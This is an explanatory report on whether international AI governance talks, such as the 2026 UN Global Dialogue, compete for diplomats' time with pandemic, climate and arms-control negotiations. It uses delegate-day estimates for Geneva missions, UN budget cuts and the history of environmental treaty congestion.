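# Does AI governance compete with other global risks for diplomatic attention?

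## What does it mean for global risks to compete for diplomatic attention?

Governments deal with risks that cross borders, such as climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence (AI), largely by negotiating with one another. Diplomats, meeting days and leaders' time are limited, and one embassy or ministry often handles several of these subjects at once. A new subject may therefore take time from older ones, and it may also bring in people and money that diplomacy would not otherwise have had.

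A small example of this competition comes from Geneva, where two sets of talks began on Monday 6 July 2026. The United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) began two weeks of talks on the PABS annex, the unfinished part of the WHO Pandemic Agreement. The annex is meant to settle how countries share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and other benefits that come from them. Countries can sign and ratify the agreement only once the annex is complete (WHO, 2026). Negotiators had two rival models and agreed on neither, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026). That week the UN Human Rights Council was also finishing its summer session, and the board of a large Geneva health organisation was meeting, according to Langrand (2026).

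### The AI Dialogue and the scientific panel

The Global Dialogue originated in a commitment in the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in September 2024. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and write a yearly report that summarises research without prescribing policy. They present the report at the Dialogue. The Assembly limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI.

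It also limited the money and time they require. The Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days, alongside another UN meeting, and the Secretary-General has to staff both bodies "within existing resources and mandates". Travel support for delegates from developing countries depends on voluntary donations. These terms limit the demand on diplomats' time, but they also leave the work to existing UN staff. Four parts of the UN system share the secretariat, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Their staff have less time for other work when they work on the Dialogue.

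The Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the panel, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, for terms from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The members had about three months to write their first report, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and released it a week before the Dialogue. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the co-chairs chose not to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise the panel's work.

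Attendance counts for the first session differ. The co-chairs' official summary gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Either count is large for a meeting that negotiated no text and whose written outcome was the co-chairs' summary. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. The mandate then ends unless the Assembly renews it.

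### Two readings of a crowded July

Many people who work in Geneva would see AI as one more item on an already full calendar. Salles and Wennmann (2025), in *Diplomacy in International Geneva*, had warned that problems were growing faster than the capacity to solve them and could overwhelm the city's institutions. Tanner and colleagues count, within roughly six weeks, a G7 summit in France with AI executives at the leaders' table, the Dialogue, the ITU's AI for Good Global Summit, the WSIS Forum on digital development and preparations for a large AI conference in Shanghai. Three of those took place in Geneva in a single week. Fruet (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, describes how disarmament diplomats and campaigners also had meetings over about two months that autumn on autonomous weapons in Geneva, cluster munitions in Laos and a range of arms issues in New York.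 Unless someone hires more staff, existing staff have to take time from other work to cover new meetings.

A more hopeful view is that AI adds ministries, money and urgency to diplomacy instead of taking them from other risks. At the Dialogue, an adviser from the White House science and technology office spoke for the United States, and the head of the European Commission's technology department spoke for the EU. China's ministries of industry, science and education helped to organise the Shanghai conference. Few of these officials would otherwise spend July negotiating about pathogens or warheads, so much of their time is added to diplomacy. The General Assembly invited companies and foundations, as well as states, to help fund the new bodies. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other avenues for cooperation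 are shrinking. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, told the opening session that it could show that the UN can act on pressing issues. If it does, talks on other subjects might benefit too.

The two readings differ over who does the work, and the Dialogue provides evidence for both. Technology officials gave several of the speeches, but the two co-chairs were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN in New York, who have to cover its whole agenda. Baerbock was less confident a few days later. Asked how the UN could give poorer countries real power over AI rules, she said that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

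### The basic terms

*Diplomatic attention* is the time and effort that leaders, ministries, diplomats and international staff give to an issue. It can be measured in *delegate-days*, each of which is one diplomat's working day in a negotiation. A diplomat who sat through the whole July round on the PABS annex spent ten delegate-days there. One who attended only the AI Dialogue in Geneva spent two, and one who stayed for the rest of the city's AI week spent five. The PABS negotiators also scheduled five days in September, five in October and ten in November, according to the dates in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). That makes 30 days in under five months, so the Dialogue by itself takes little time compared with the pandemic talks, but the wider run of AI meetings takes a substantial amount.

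*Negotiating capacity* is a state's ability to follow and shape talks, and it depends on staff, expertise, money and experience. The PABS talks are partly about the wording of standard contracts with vaccine manufacturers. A country with a diplomat in the room and no lawyer to advise on those contracts can follow the discussion but will struggle to change the text.

*Treaty bandwidth* is the number of agreements that states can negotiate, ratify and carry out at the same time. The work continues after a treaty is adopted. Each government that wants to join the Pandemic Agreement, for example, will have to check it against national law, usually take it through parliament, and then meet its obligations every year. A justice ministry with two treaty lawyers might manage one such agreement a year, even if the country's diplomats have helped to write several.

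*Crowding out* means that one issue receives less attention or makes less progress than it otherwise would have because another issue received more attention. Suppose a small mission has one official who follows both health and technology. If that official goes to the Dialogue on 6 July and leaves the country's seat at the PABS talks empty, the Dialogue has crowded out two delegate-days of pandemic diplomacy, unless the mission had never planned to fill the seat.

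*Issue linkage* means negotiating two or more issues together to reach a joint settlement. The PABS annex is an example, because developing countries want vaccines and other benefits in return for quick access to pathogens, and the Pandemic Agreement puts the two on an equal footing. Linkage is *substantive* when the issues affect each other, as AI and nuclear command systems do. It is *tactical* when a government links unrelated issues to gain bargaining leverage, for example by withholding support for AI rules until it gets more climate finance.

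### Rival, independent and complementary issues

Two issues are rivals when more attention to one means less for the other. The clearest case is a resource that can't be shared, such as a single delegate with two meetings at the same time. Issues are independent when work on one doesn't affect the other. They may be nearly independent for a large government that sends technology officials to the AI talks and health officials to the PABS talks, at least until both teams need the same minister to approve their instructions.

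When issues are complementary, work on one advances the other. The UN panel's report and the International AI Safety Report, a separate expert assessment, both cover biosecurity. Requiring developers to test whether their models help people produce dangerous pathogens would serve both pandemic prevention and AI safety. At the Dialogue, Secretary-General António Guterres urged that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030, which would advance climate policy through AI governance.

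Whether two issues compete can depend on the resource and the state involved. AI and climate change may compete for an hour in a prime minister's diary but complement each other in the design of electricity policy. The answer can also vary between states, since a diplomatic mission of three people faces different choices from a mission of a hundred.

### The main forums in December 2026

The Dialogue and the scientific panel are the UN's general forums on AI. Host governments organise a separate series of summits outside the UN, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi. Some work carries over between the two. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes how civil-society groups worked on submissions to the Dialogue during and after the New Delhi summit.

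Climate diplomacy centres on the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992, whose members meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026, two days late. Countries agreed on 36 agenda items but not on the overall political pact, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

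The main instrument for pandemics is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a binding treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025. It cannot open for signature until its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) is adopted. Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026, and now aim for May 2027.

Arms control has many forums, and three matter most here.

- The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the Geneva treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. It works by a consensus rule, so a decision passes only if no participating state formally objects. In November 2026 its members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons after Russia refused the word "negotiate", as Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recounts.
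- The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and commits its members to pursue disarmament. Members normally review it every five years, and the review of May 2026 ended in deadlock.
- The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no system for verifying that members comply, and in 2022 they set up a working group to look for ways of strengthening it.

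### What would show crowding out

In 2026 AI meetings multiplied, while the NPT review failed, the PABS negotiators missed their deadline and COP31 ended without its pact. This timing is weak evidence that AI drew diplomatic attention away from other risks, because each failure has a more direct explanation. The NPT conference broke down over Iran, and the previous two, in 2015 and 2022, had also broken down over single regional disputes, as Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*. At COP31 in Antalya, the obstacle was fossil fuels. In the PABS talks, governments disagree about who controls pathogen data and how early manufacturers should face binding contracts. The World Health Assembly also gave the PABS negotiators an extra year on 22 May, more than six weeks before the Dialogue opened, although consultations for the Dialogue had been running since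 January.

Attention to several issues may also fall for a common reason. Geneva Policy Outlook's *Reimagining Multilateralism and the Role of International Geneva* describes budget cuts and falling political support across the city's institutions. Health Policy Watch's *Two-Speed Multilateralism* treats the stalled climate and pandemic talks as parts of one wider UN crisis. A foreign ministry that loses a tenth of its budget will send fewer people to negotiations on every issue, so attention to two issues can fall without either having drawn it from the other. Attention to two issues can also rise while one takes attention from the other. If a new outbreak doubles the attention that governments give to pandemics, it might have tripled that attention had AI not been on the agenda.

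Measuring crowding out means comparing what missions did with what they would have done without AI work. Nobody can observe the second directly, but similar states that did no AI work can stand in for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that missions that took on AI work in 2026 went from an average of 20 statements in the PABS talks to 12, while missions of similar size that did no AI work went from 20 to 14. The first group lost eight statements each, but six of those would probably have been lost anyway, so the estimated crowding out is two statements per mission. This estimate holds only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI, so a researcher would need to check that they did so in earlier years. Missions that volunteer for AI work may well be better staffed, which would hide some of the effect.

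The result also depends on whether the researcher measures attention or progress. Negotiations can move slowly even when governments give them a great deal of time. After the September round of PABS talks, several delegations told Ramakrishnan that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. In the CCW, one objection can block a decision, so larger delegations from the other members would not have overcome Russia's objection.

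## Which diplomatic resources are limited, and who runs short first?

One issue can crowd out another only if both need something that governments can't quickly get more of. Five resources might qualify: leaders' time, the diplomats in permanent missions, technical specialists, the staff and services of international secretariats, and national governments' capacity to ratify agreements and carry them out. More money can expand some of these within a year or two but hardly increases others. AI draws on them unevenly, because it uses the same ambassadors and interpreters as other subjects but brings many of its own experts.

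### Leaders' time and summit agendas

Leaders' time is the most fixed of the five resources, because nobody can add hours to a president's week. Every global risk competes for it, as do wars, trade disputes and domestic politics. Hosts set much of a summit's agenda, as the United States does for the G20 in 2026, and a host that adds a session on AI usually has to shorten another.

Leaders' meetings also cluster. Heads of state and government come to New York each September for the General Assembly's general debate, and organisers place other events around it. In 2026 WHO members finished a round of PABS talks on 18 September, ahead of an Assembly meeting on pandemics, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). The UN committee that plans the meeting calendar drafted a resolution for 2026, printed in the UN's *Report of the Committee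 on Conferences for 2025* (2025), that asked governments to consider not holding side events during the general debate, so that all countries could take a meaningful part. Governments adopted the final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Pattern of conferences* (2025), without a vote. The request matters most to small delegations, which can't send a different minister to each side event as large countries can.

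Negotiators can work for months without their leaders, but they often need a minister's approval to accept a final compromise. Two sets of talks with different negotiators can therefore need the same minister at the same time. COP31 and the CCW's review conference were both due to end on 20 November 2026, so a foreign minister might have had to approve a position on fossil fuels for the talks in Antalya and one on autonomous weapons for the talks in Geneva on the same afternoon.

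Governments reduce such clashes by delegating. An environment minister can settle most climate questions and a digital minister most AI questions, so only disputes they can't resolve reach the head of government. AI therefore competes with climate and pandemics much more for a head of government's time than for a minister's.

### Permanent missions

A permanent mission is a country's embassy to the UN or another international organisation, and its diplomats do much of the day-to-day negotiating. Switzerland's foreign ministry, the FDFA, says more than 175 states have one in Geneva, with about 4,000 staff altogether. That averages about 23 people per state, and not all of them negotiate. The total doesn't seem to have grown with the agenda. The news site Swissinfo reported that 4,211 people worked in Geneva's missions and consulates in 2018, though that count may include a slightly wider group.

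Countries vary widely around the average. A Swiss government count lists 185 permanent missions to the UN in Geneva, but only 38 separate missions to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and 15 separate delegations to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing forum for negotiating arms-control treaties. Not every country belongs to those two bodies, but most members cover trade or disarmament from the same office that handles health, human rights and AI. In a small mission, one person may follow all these subjects.

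A foreign ministry needs at least one budget cycle to add a post, because it has to find the money, choose someone and move them abroad. In the meantime, small missions make up for limited staff by working in groups. UN Geneva hosted 738 meetings of regional and other groups of states in 2024, according to the UN's *Report of the Secretary-General on the pattern of conferences (A/80/94) Supplementary information* (2025). The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, held 169 of them and the African Group held 56. A group lets a country influence a text without having its own diplomat in every room. In the PABS talks, the African Group put forward one of the two rival models, and more than 80 states jointly submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025, as Buder recounts. Coordination also takes staff time, because someone has to attend the group's own meetings.

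Delegations can also save staff by joining meetings online, and WHO has run its PABS rounds in hybrid form. Some governments resist making this standard practice. At the Committee on Conferences in September 2025, one delegate accepted that short-staffed missions might want to join remotely, but argued that official UN meetings should take place in person unless states decided otherwise for a particular meeting.

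Part of the shortage comes from governments' reluctance to drop subjects. The General Assembly discusses about 215 agenda items and sub-items every year, and in 2024 about one in five led to no resolution or decision, according to the UN Secretariat's 2025 *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review*. When the Assembly renews a resolution on a recurring subject, the text is very similar to the last one more than half the time. More than 85 per cent of the mandates now in force (instructions from governments to the UN) have no provision for review or termination. The AI Dialogue is unusual because its mandate lapses after the 2027 session unless the Assembly renews it.

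Diplomats also have a great deal to read. The Secretariat published more than 1,100 reports in 2024, and those to the UN's main political bodies averaged about 11,300 words. If all the reports were that long, they would total some 12 million words, which would take one person about 100 eight-hour days to read at 250 words a minute. Nobody reads them all, and most have few readers, but a mission still has to work out which ones matter to its country. The same UN review found that delegations drafting a resolution often have to consult many UN offices to get the information they need, which is hardest for smaller delegations.

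### Technical specialists

Some negotiations depend on questions that a general diplomat can't answer, such as whether a contract would bind a vaccine manufacturer or whether a test of an AI model shows anything about its safety. Specialists take years to train, and most can't switch subjects. An expert on gene sequences can't easily take over a discussion of machine-learning evaluations, so work on AI draws fewer specialists than general diplomats away from other risks.

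AI has also attracted new public funding. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the EU allocated €1 billion to carry out and enforce its AI Act, according to the London policy institute Chatham House. New staff at AI safety institutes and digital ministries spare diplomats some of the technical work.

These specialists are still scarce. Chatham House argues that regulators can't hire enough technical staff to match the companies they oversee, and that the diplomats who would have to negotiate AI agreements remain largely unaware of the technology's implications. It cites industry estimates that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026. A government that wants to hire an AI researcher is therefore competing mainly with companies rather than with its own climate and health teams.

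However, some experts can work on more than one subject. A biosecurity expert might advise on the PABS annex, in the working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (which meets for 15 days a year), and on tests of whether AI models could help someone make a pathogen. Treaty lawyers also work across subjects.

Experienced chairs are also scarce. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, came back in November 2026 to help lead the PABS talks. She had earlier co-chaired the negotiation of the Pandemic Agreement. A chair needs the trust of opposing groups and a detailed memory of earlier drafts, and a government can't replace either quickly.

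France can assign an ambassador to a single subject, but a country with three diplomats in Geneva can't. Some governments have created such posts for technology, including Denmark, which appointed a technology ambassador in 2017. A post like this adds capacity if the ministry hires a new envoy, but not if it gives the title to its existing cyber or disarmament ambassador, who then has more to do.

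### Secretariats and conference services

International meetings need rooms, interpreters, translators and officials who know the subject. The UN80 Initiative, a reform programme that Guterres launched in March 2025 for the UN's eightieth year, included a review of mandates that counted 27,000 UN meetings in 2024. The Secretariat supported more than 240 intergovernmental bodies in 2025, eight more than a decade earlier, after governments had created over 60 and closed over 50. Meetings and documents cost more than $360 million in direct expenses in 2024, over a tenth of the regular budget, not including the time officials spend on research and drafting.

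More than 15 per cent of the General Assembly's resolutions in 2024 asked for new work "within existing resources". Such resolutions are over four times as common as in 2000, and the Assembly used the same phrase for the AI Dialogue and the scientific panel. Staff have to fit the new work around their existing duties, and governments seldom say which duties to cut back.

When he presented the review, Guterres said that the number of meetings and reports was pushing the system "to the breaking point", according to a UN press release. The meeting figures alone don't prove this. The number of meetings peaked in 2019, fell during the COVID-19 pandemic and has risen strongly since, but in 2024 it was still below the peak. More than three quarters of the 2024 meetings also took place without interpretation (20,350, compared with 6,247 with interpretation, according to the Secretariat's detailed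 figures). Geneva hosted the most meetings, about 8,500.

Some of the expensive interpreted time also goes to waste. In 2024 the official bodies that met in New York lost 62,105 minutes to late starts and early finishes, equal to about 345 three-hour meetings. They also cancelled 495 meetings, and staff reassigned only 153 of those slots. These bodies used 73 per cent of the meeting time available to them, while the Human Rights Council in Geneva used 95 per cent. Better planning could therefore have recovered some of the unused time in New York.

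The loss of money and staff since then is stronger evidence of strain. *UN faces 'race to bankruptcy' as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (Global Issues, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Guterres proposed a revised 2026 budget with 11,594 posts, 18.8 per cent fewer than in 2025. The proposal protected programmes for the poorest countries and small island states. The Assembly then approved $3.45 billion for 2026, 7 per cent less than the year before, and cut 2,900 positions, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. By May 2026 Guterres was reporting a 21 per cent reduction in Secretariat posts, according to IISD, a research organisation that follows UN negotiations. If the Secretariat supported as many meetings as in 2024 with 21 per cent fewer posts, each post would cover about 27 per cent more meetings. The real increase varies between departments, because the cuts fell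 mainly on larger departments and administrative functions.

Meeting services have shrunk too. UN Geneva told organisers in 2025 that it would provide interpretation only for meetings on the official calendar, in one three-hour block each morning and one each afternoon, and would not move calendar sessions to other dates. In New York the UN stopped holding meetings after 6 p.m. and limited the number with interpretation, according to Ynet's *Impoverished UN moves to 'austerity measures' after Trump turns of cash tap*. The evening limit matters in negotiations because delegates often make their last concessions in long sessions just before a deadline. Early in 2026 the UN also cut sign-language interpretation and live captioning (Slator, *United Nations Lacks Funds to Ensure Language Accessibility*). Countries protested the cuts at the Human Rights Council, according to a February newsletter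 from the news site Geneva Solutions.

Informal meetings are affected first. UN Geneva gives priority to official meetings that governments have mandated, and a UN spokesperson told Swissinfo that, as far as the office knew, its savings had not yet caused any official intergovernmental meeting to be cancelled. The two-day AI Dialogue has this priority, but a lunchtime consultation among 20 delegations on a difficult paragraph does not, whatever its subject. Delegates can still meet in a café or at an embassy, but without interpreters, which gives an advantage to those who work comfortably in English.

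How far AI competes with other risks for these services depends on the organisation. WHO, the ITU and the climate secretariat have their own staff, so an ITU official who prepares an AI summit takes no time from the officials who support the PABS talks. But UN Geneva's interpreters and conference staff serve many subjects. In 2024 Geneva sent 52 of them to the climate conference, COP29. If it supplied COP31 in the same way in November 2026, the climate talks and the CCW conference on autonomous weapons drew on the same staff in the same week. This pool is hard to enlarge during a financial crisis because new staff need training and a budget. Governments can ease the crisis quickly by paying their dues on time.

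### Ratification and implementation

The last bottleneck is the capacity to review and approve treaties. A government can hire more lawyers to check finished texts against national law, but it can't easily make its parliament sit longer.

Several texts may reach parliaments at about the same time. The Pandemic Agreement may open for signature in 2027 if negotiators finish the PABS annex on time. Governments are due to finish a UN convention on international tax cooperation by September 2027. Talks on a protocol to the UN's cybercrime convention are scheduled to start in December 2026. A justice ministry might receive all three texts within a year or two.

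AI has added little to this ratification queue so far. The Dialogue produces no text to ratify, and the CCW's members have only agreed to work on one. The main exception is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. National AI laws may take more of legislators' time, because they compete with climate and health bills for the same drafting offices and committee hours. A count of diplomatic meetings wouldn't include this competition.

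International bodies also run short at this stage. The committees that check whether states comply with human rights treaties had a backlog of 332 national reports in January 2026, according to *UN financial crisis*, by the Geneva campaign group ISHR. Governments had already written these reports. To save money, the UN has shortened sessions of at least five of the committees by a week or more. A future AI treaty with a reporting system would also need a body to read its reports, and if governments paid for that body from the same shrinking budget, reports under other treaties could wait longer.

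### One month in Geneva, counted in delegate-days

November 2026 had 21 working days, so a mission with three diplomats had 63 delegate-days. The ninth round of PABS talks ran from 2 to 13 November, and one seat there took 10 days. The CCW review conference ran from 16 to 20 November (Travers 2026, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*), and one seat there took five. Together the two seats took 15 of the 63 days, which left plenty of time.

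However, both meetings required more work than filling one seat. Suppose the PABS negotiators split into two drafting rooms in their second week. A country that wanted to follow both would have needed another five delegate-days. Suppose too that each day in a meeting required half a day of preparation and reporting, a modest allowance given that negotiators held seven days of informal consultations before the ten-day round in July. The 20 days in meetings would then have become 30 delegate-days, almost half of the mission's month.

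The UN's draft calendar listed many other meetings in Geneva. The Human Rights Council's working group was due to hold its Universal Periodic Review, which examines each country's human rights record in turn, from 2 to 13 November. Members of the CCW's protocols on landmines and other explosives were due to meet from 9 to 13 November. The board of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, was due to meet from 23 to 27 November, and members of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines from 30 November. With one seat at each meeting, the month looked like this.

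| Dates in November | Meetings followed | Delegate-days in rooms | With preparation and reporting | Available to a mission of three | Available to a mission of thirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–6 | PABS talks; human rights review | 10 | 15 | 15 | 150 |
| 9–13 | PABS talks in two rooms; human rights review; CCW protocols | 20 | 30 | 15 | 150 |
| 16–20 | CCW review conference | 5 | 7.5 | 15 | 150 |
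| 23–27 | UNCTAD board | 5 | 7.5 | 15 | 150 |
| 30 | Mine-ban treaty | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 30 |
| Whole month | | 41 | 61.5 | 63 | 630 |

The mission of three had enough delegate-days for the month as a whole, with one and a half to spare, but in the week of 9 to 13 November it had 15 and needed 30. Even if it had postponed all preparation and reporting, three people would still have had four meetings to cover. The mission could have cut its workload to 15 delegate-days by dropping the CCW protocol meetings and the second PABS room, which took seven and a half each. The country would then have had no say in half of the pandemic drafting in the week the round ended.

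This estimate is generous because it leaves no time for illness, visiting ministers, group meetings or any of the dozens of other organisations in Geneva. WTO members also held their second "Fish Week" on fishing subsidies that autumn, which Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026) covered on 11 November. If the foreign ministry had borrowed one of the three diplomats for COP31, the mission would have had only ten diplomat-days in the crowded week and would have had to cut another meeting. The calendar marked the dates of the human rights review as provisional, but even without the review the mission would have needed 22.5 diplomat-days that week.

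AI did not cause this shortage. The only meeting in the table that dealt with AI was the CCW review conference, and it fell in a week when the mission had half its time free. A two-day AI meeting with one day of preparation would have taken three delegate-days. The mission could have spared them in the week of 16 November, but a week earlier it would have had to give up part of the PABS talks or the human rights review. Whether an AI meeting takes delegates away from other issues therefore depends on its date. In July the Dialogue opened on the first day of a PABS round, the kind of overlap that forces a small mission to choose between issues. A count of meetings over a whole year would not show these overlaps.

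A mission of thirty had 630 delegate-days in November. Sending three people to every meeting in the table would have taken about 185 of those days, including preparation. In the crowded week, it would have taken 90 of the 150 available. The ambassador would not have had to choose between pandemics and weapons, and an AI meeting would have made no visible difference.

Large missions can still run short within a single team. Suppose three of the thirty diplomats cover health. Filling one seat in each PABS room from 9 to 13 November, with preparation and reporting, would have taken 15 delegate-days, which is all the time the three had. The disarmament team might have had time to spare but would not have known the health texts. The ministry could have sent health lawyers from the capital for the week, or had them join online. A poorer country might have had no such lawyers, and would then have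 been limited by expertise as much as by the number of its diplomats in Geneva.

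## What happened when environmental and health negotiations multiplied?

AI diplomacy is only a few years old, so there is little evidence yet of how it affects other negotiations. Environmental diplomacy went through a similar expansion earlier. Governments had fewer than three dozen multilateral environmental agreements in 1972, and by the early 1990s they were negotiating about a dozen important texts at once. Health diplomacy went through a smaller expansion between 2022 and 2024, when WHO members negotiated two pandemic texts at the same time. In both fields, small countries struggled to take part, but governments still finished most of the texts.

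### Treaty congestion in the early 1990s

*Treaty congestion* is the strain on states and secretariats when many overlapping treaties and negotiations run at once. The American law professor Edith Brown Weiss helped popularize the term. Brown Weiss (1993), in *International Environmental Law*, described the congestion as an ironic side effect of success. Governments had learned to negotiate environmental agreements quickly, but many no longer had enough trained people to take part in the talks and carry out the results.

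Brown Weiss counted nearly 900 legal instruments with important environmental provisions, including non-binding texts and agreements between two countries. Hicks (1999), in *Treaty Congestion in International Environmental Law*, cites a UN register that listed only 139 environmental treaties in 1989. The smaller number is a better guide to a ministry's workload, because no country takes part in all 900.

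Each negotiation took considerable time. Brown Weiss put a normal one at four or five sessions of one to two weeks each, spread over 18 months to two years, which comes to between 20 and 50 delegate-days for one seat. The talks on the climate convention took six two-week sessions in less than 16 months, or 60 delegate-days, plus informal meetings and those of the UN's climate science panel. More than half a dozen other environmental negotiations were going on at about the same time. A country that followed the climate talks and six ordinary negotiations over two years would have needed between 180 and 360 delegate-days for one seat in each. With half a day of preparation and reporting for each day of meetings, the total would have been between 270 and 540 days. One diplomat works about 440 days in two years, so environmental talks alone could have taken up more than one full-time post.

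Many countries complained about these demands. Richer governments paid for some delegates from developing countries, but Brown Weiss reports that many of those countries still sent incomplete delegations and sometimes missed whole sessions.

Congestion also affected the texts. No organisation had the power to coordinate the talks, and Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister of New Zealand, warned that each new negotiation risked repeating earlier work. Brown Weiss noted the opposite problem, that negotiators copied wording from earlier treaties because their governments had already cleared it, even where different wording would have suited the subject better. The climate convention, the biodiversity convention and a set of non-binding forest principles all dealt with forest management, so negotiators had to check informally that the obligations were consistent.

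The strain continued after governments adopted the treaties. Each treaty normally had its own secretariat, meetings, scientific advice, funding arrangements and monitoring, and the same national officials had to deal with all of them. According to Brown Weiss, even industrialised countries with large bureaucracies were showing signs of overload.

However, congestion didn't stop governments from reaching agreement. They finished both the climate and biodiversity conventions in time for the Rio conference of June 1992, and by then they could negotiate a complicated environmental agreement in under two years. After that, agreements usually took three years or more to enter into force. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, was adopted in March 1989 and entered into force in May 1992, though the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took only about 16 months.

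This evidence is mostly observational. Nobody compared the crowded years with similar years that had fewer negotiations, and Brown Weiss noted that there was little data on how well governments carried out environmental agreements. Almost two decades later, Anton (2012), in *'Treaty Congestion' in International Environmental Law*, said only that the number of instruments had "arguably" hampered implementation, and emphasized the lack of coordination between them. Brown Weiss argued for a more efficient process that all countries could manage, and did not conclude that governments should negotiate less. She also expected non-binding texts to grow faster than treaties, because they are easier to agree and cost less to negotiate. Most AI diplomacy so far has followed that pattern.

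### The negotiation burden of ten agreements

*Measuring the Negotiation Burden of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Muñoz, Thrasher and Najam, 2009) is the most direct attempt to measure the negotiating load. It tracks the time, money and decisions that each of ten leading environmental agreements involved from 1992 to 2007. For time, it counts only the days of the most important meetings.

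The combined budgets of the ten secretariats grew fastest, from $8.18 million in 1992 to $75.83 million in 2007, about nine times as much. Meeting time levelled off at around 115 days a year, and the number of decisions at about 185 a year. The Pardee Center, the Boston University institute where the three worked, counted 1,626 meeting days over the 16 years. That averages about 102 a year, so there must have been fewer meeting days in some years before the number settled at 115.

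Filling one seat at all these meetings would have taken 115 days a year, or about 173 with preparation and reporting. One diplomat could just about have managed that if the meetings had never overlapped or held sessions in several rooms at once.

Meeting time may have stopped growing because the system was maturing, as Muñoz and colleagues suggest. A mature treaty may need fewer long sessions than one whose rules governments are still writing. Governments may also have reached the limit of what they could staff and refused to schedule more meetings. The totals are consistent with either explanation. If older treaties need less time as they mature, diplomats will have some time for AI. If the calendar was already full, new meetings on AI would have to replace others.

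Meeting days are also an incomplete measure, because a day with one session counts the same as a day with six parallel sessions. The count can therefore miss a lot of negotiation, as it does for the climate talks.

### Climate conferences since 2015

The yearly climate conference still lasts about two weeks, but governments do more in that time. Attendance rose by 78 per cent between COP21 in Paris in 2015 and COP29 in Baku in 2024, from 30,372 to 54,148, according to the magazine UN Today. Over the same period, agenda items increased by 21 per cent and official documents by 27 per cent.

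Most of the extra people were not government negotiators. The UNFCCC secretariat's *Information on past sessions and regional distribution of observer organizations* (2023) lists each group separately. Its total for Paris is higher than UN Today's, mainly because it includes more than 7,000 staff and temporary participants.

| At the yearly climate conference | 2015 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
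| Everyone registered, including staff | 37,950 | 49,716 | +31% |
| Government delegates | 19,394 | 21,508 | +11% |
| Agenda items | 133 | 164 | +23% |
| People appointed to lead talks on an item | 71 | 117 | +65% |
| Rooms for negotiations and related meetings | 32 | 25 | −22% |

The number of people leading talks rose most, which adds to the demand for experienced chairs. The secretariat also raised the limit on simultaneous negotiating sessions from four to six, while the number of meeting days stayed the same. Over ten working days, a country that wanted a delegate in every session would have needed 60 delegate-days instead of 40.

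Between 1995 and 2023, the number of provisional agenda items rose by 50 per cent for the UNFCCC's main decision-making bodies and by 87 per cent for the technical bodies that prepare their work, according to its *Options for reducing overlapping items on the provisional agendas* (2024). Governments had also instructed the secretariat to hold workshops, dialogues and other events, a record 44 of which took place during the 2023 sessions. Unfinished items carry over to the next session, making its agenda longer.

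Allan and Bhandary (2024), in *What's on the Agenda?*, catalogued 218 climate agendas from 1995 to 2019 and found a steady increase in work that did not simply follow the rounds of treaty negotiation. The number of items jumped when talks on the Paris Agreement began and then stayed fairly high. Negotiators still have work after a treaty is finished, because they write its detailed rules and review how governments apply them. Agenda counts are an imperfect measure of this work, since an item on education counts the same as one on loss and damage (help for countries that climate change has already harmed), which takes far more negotiating time.

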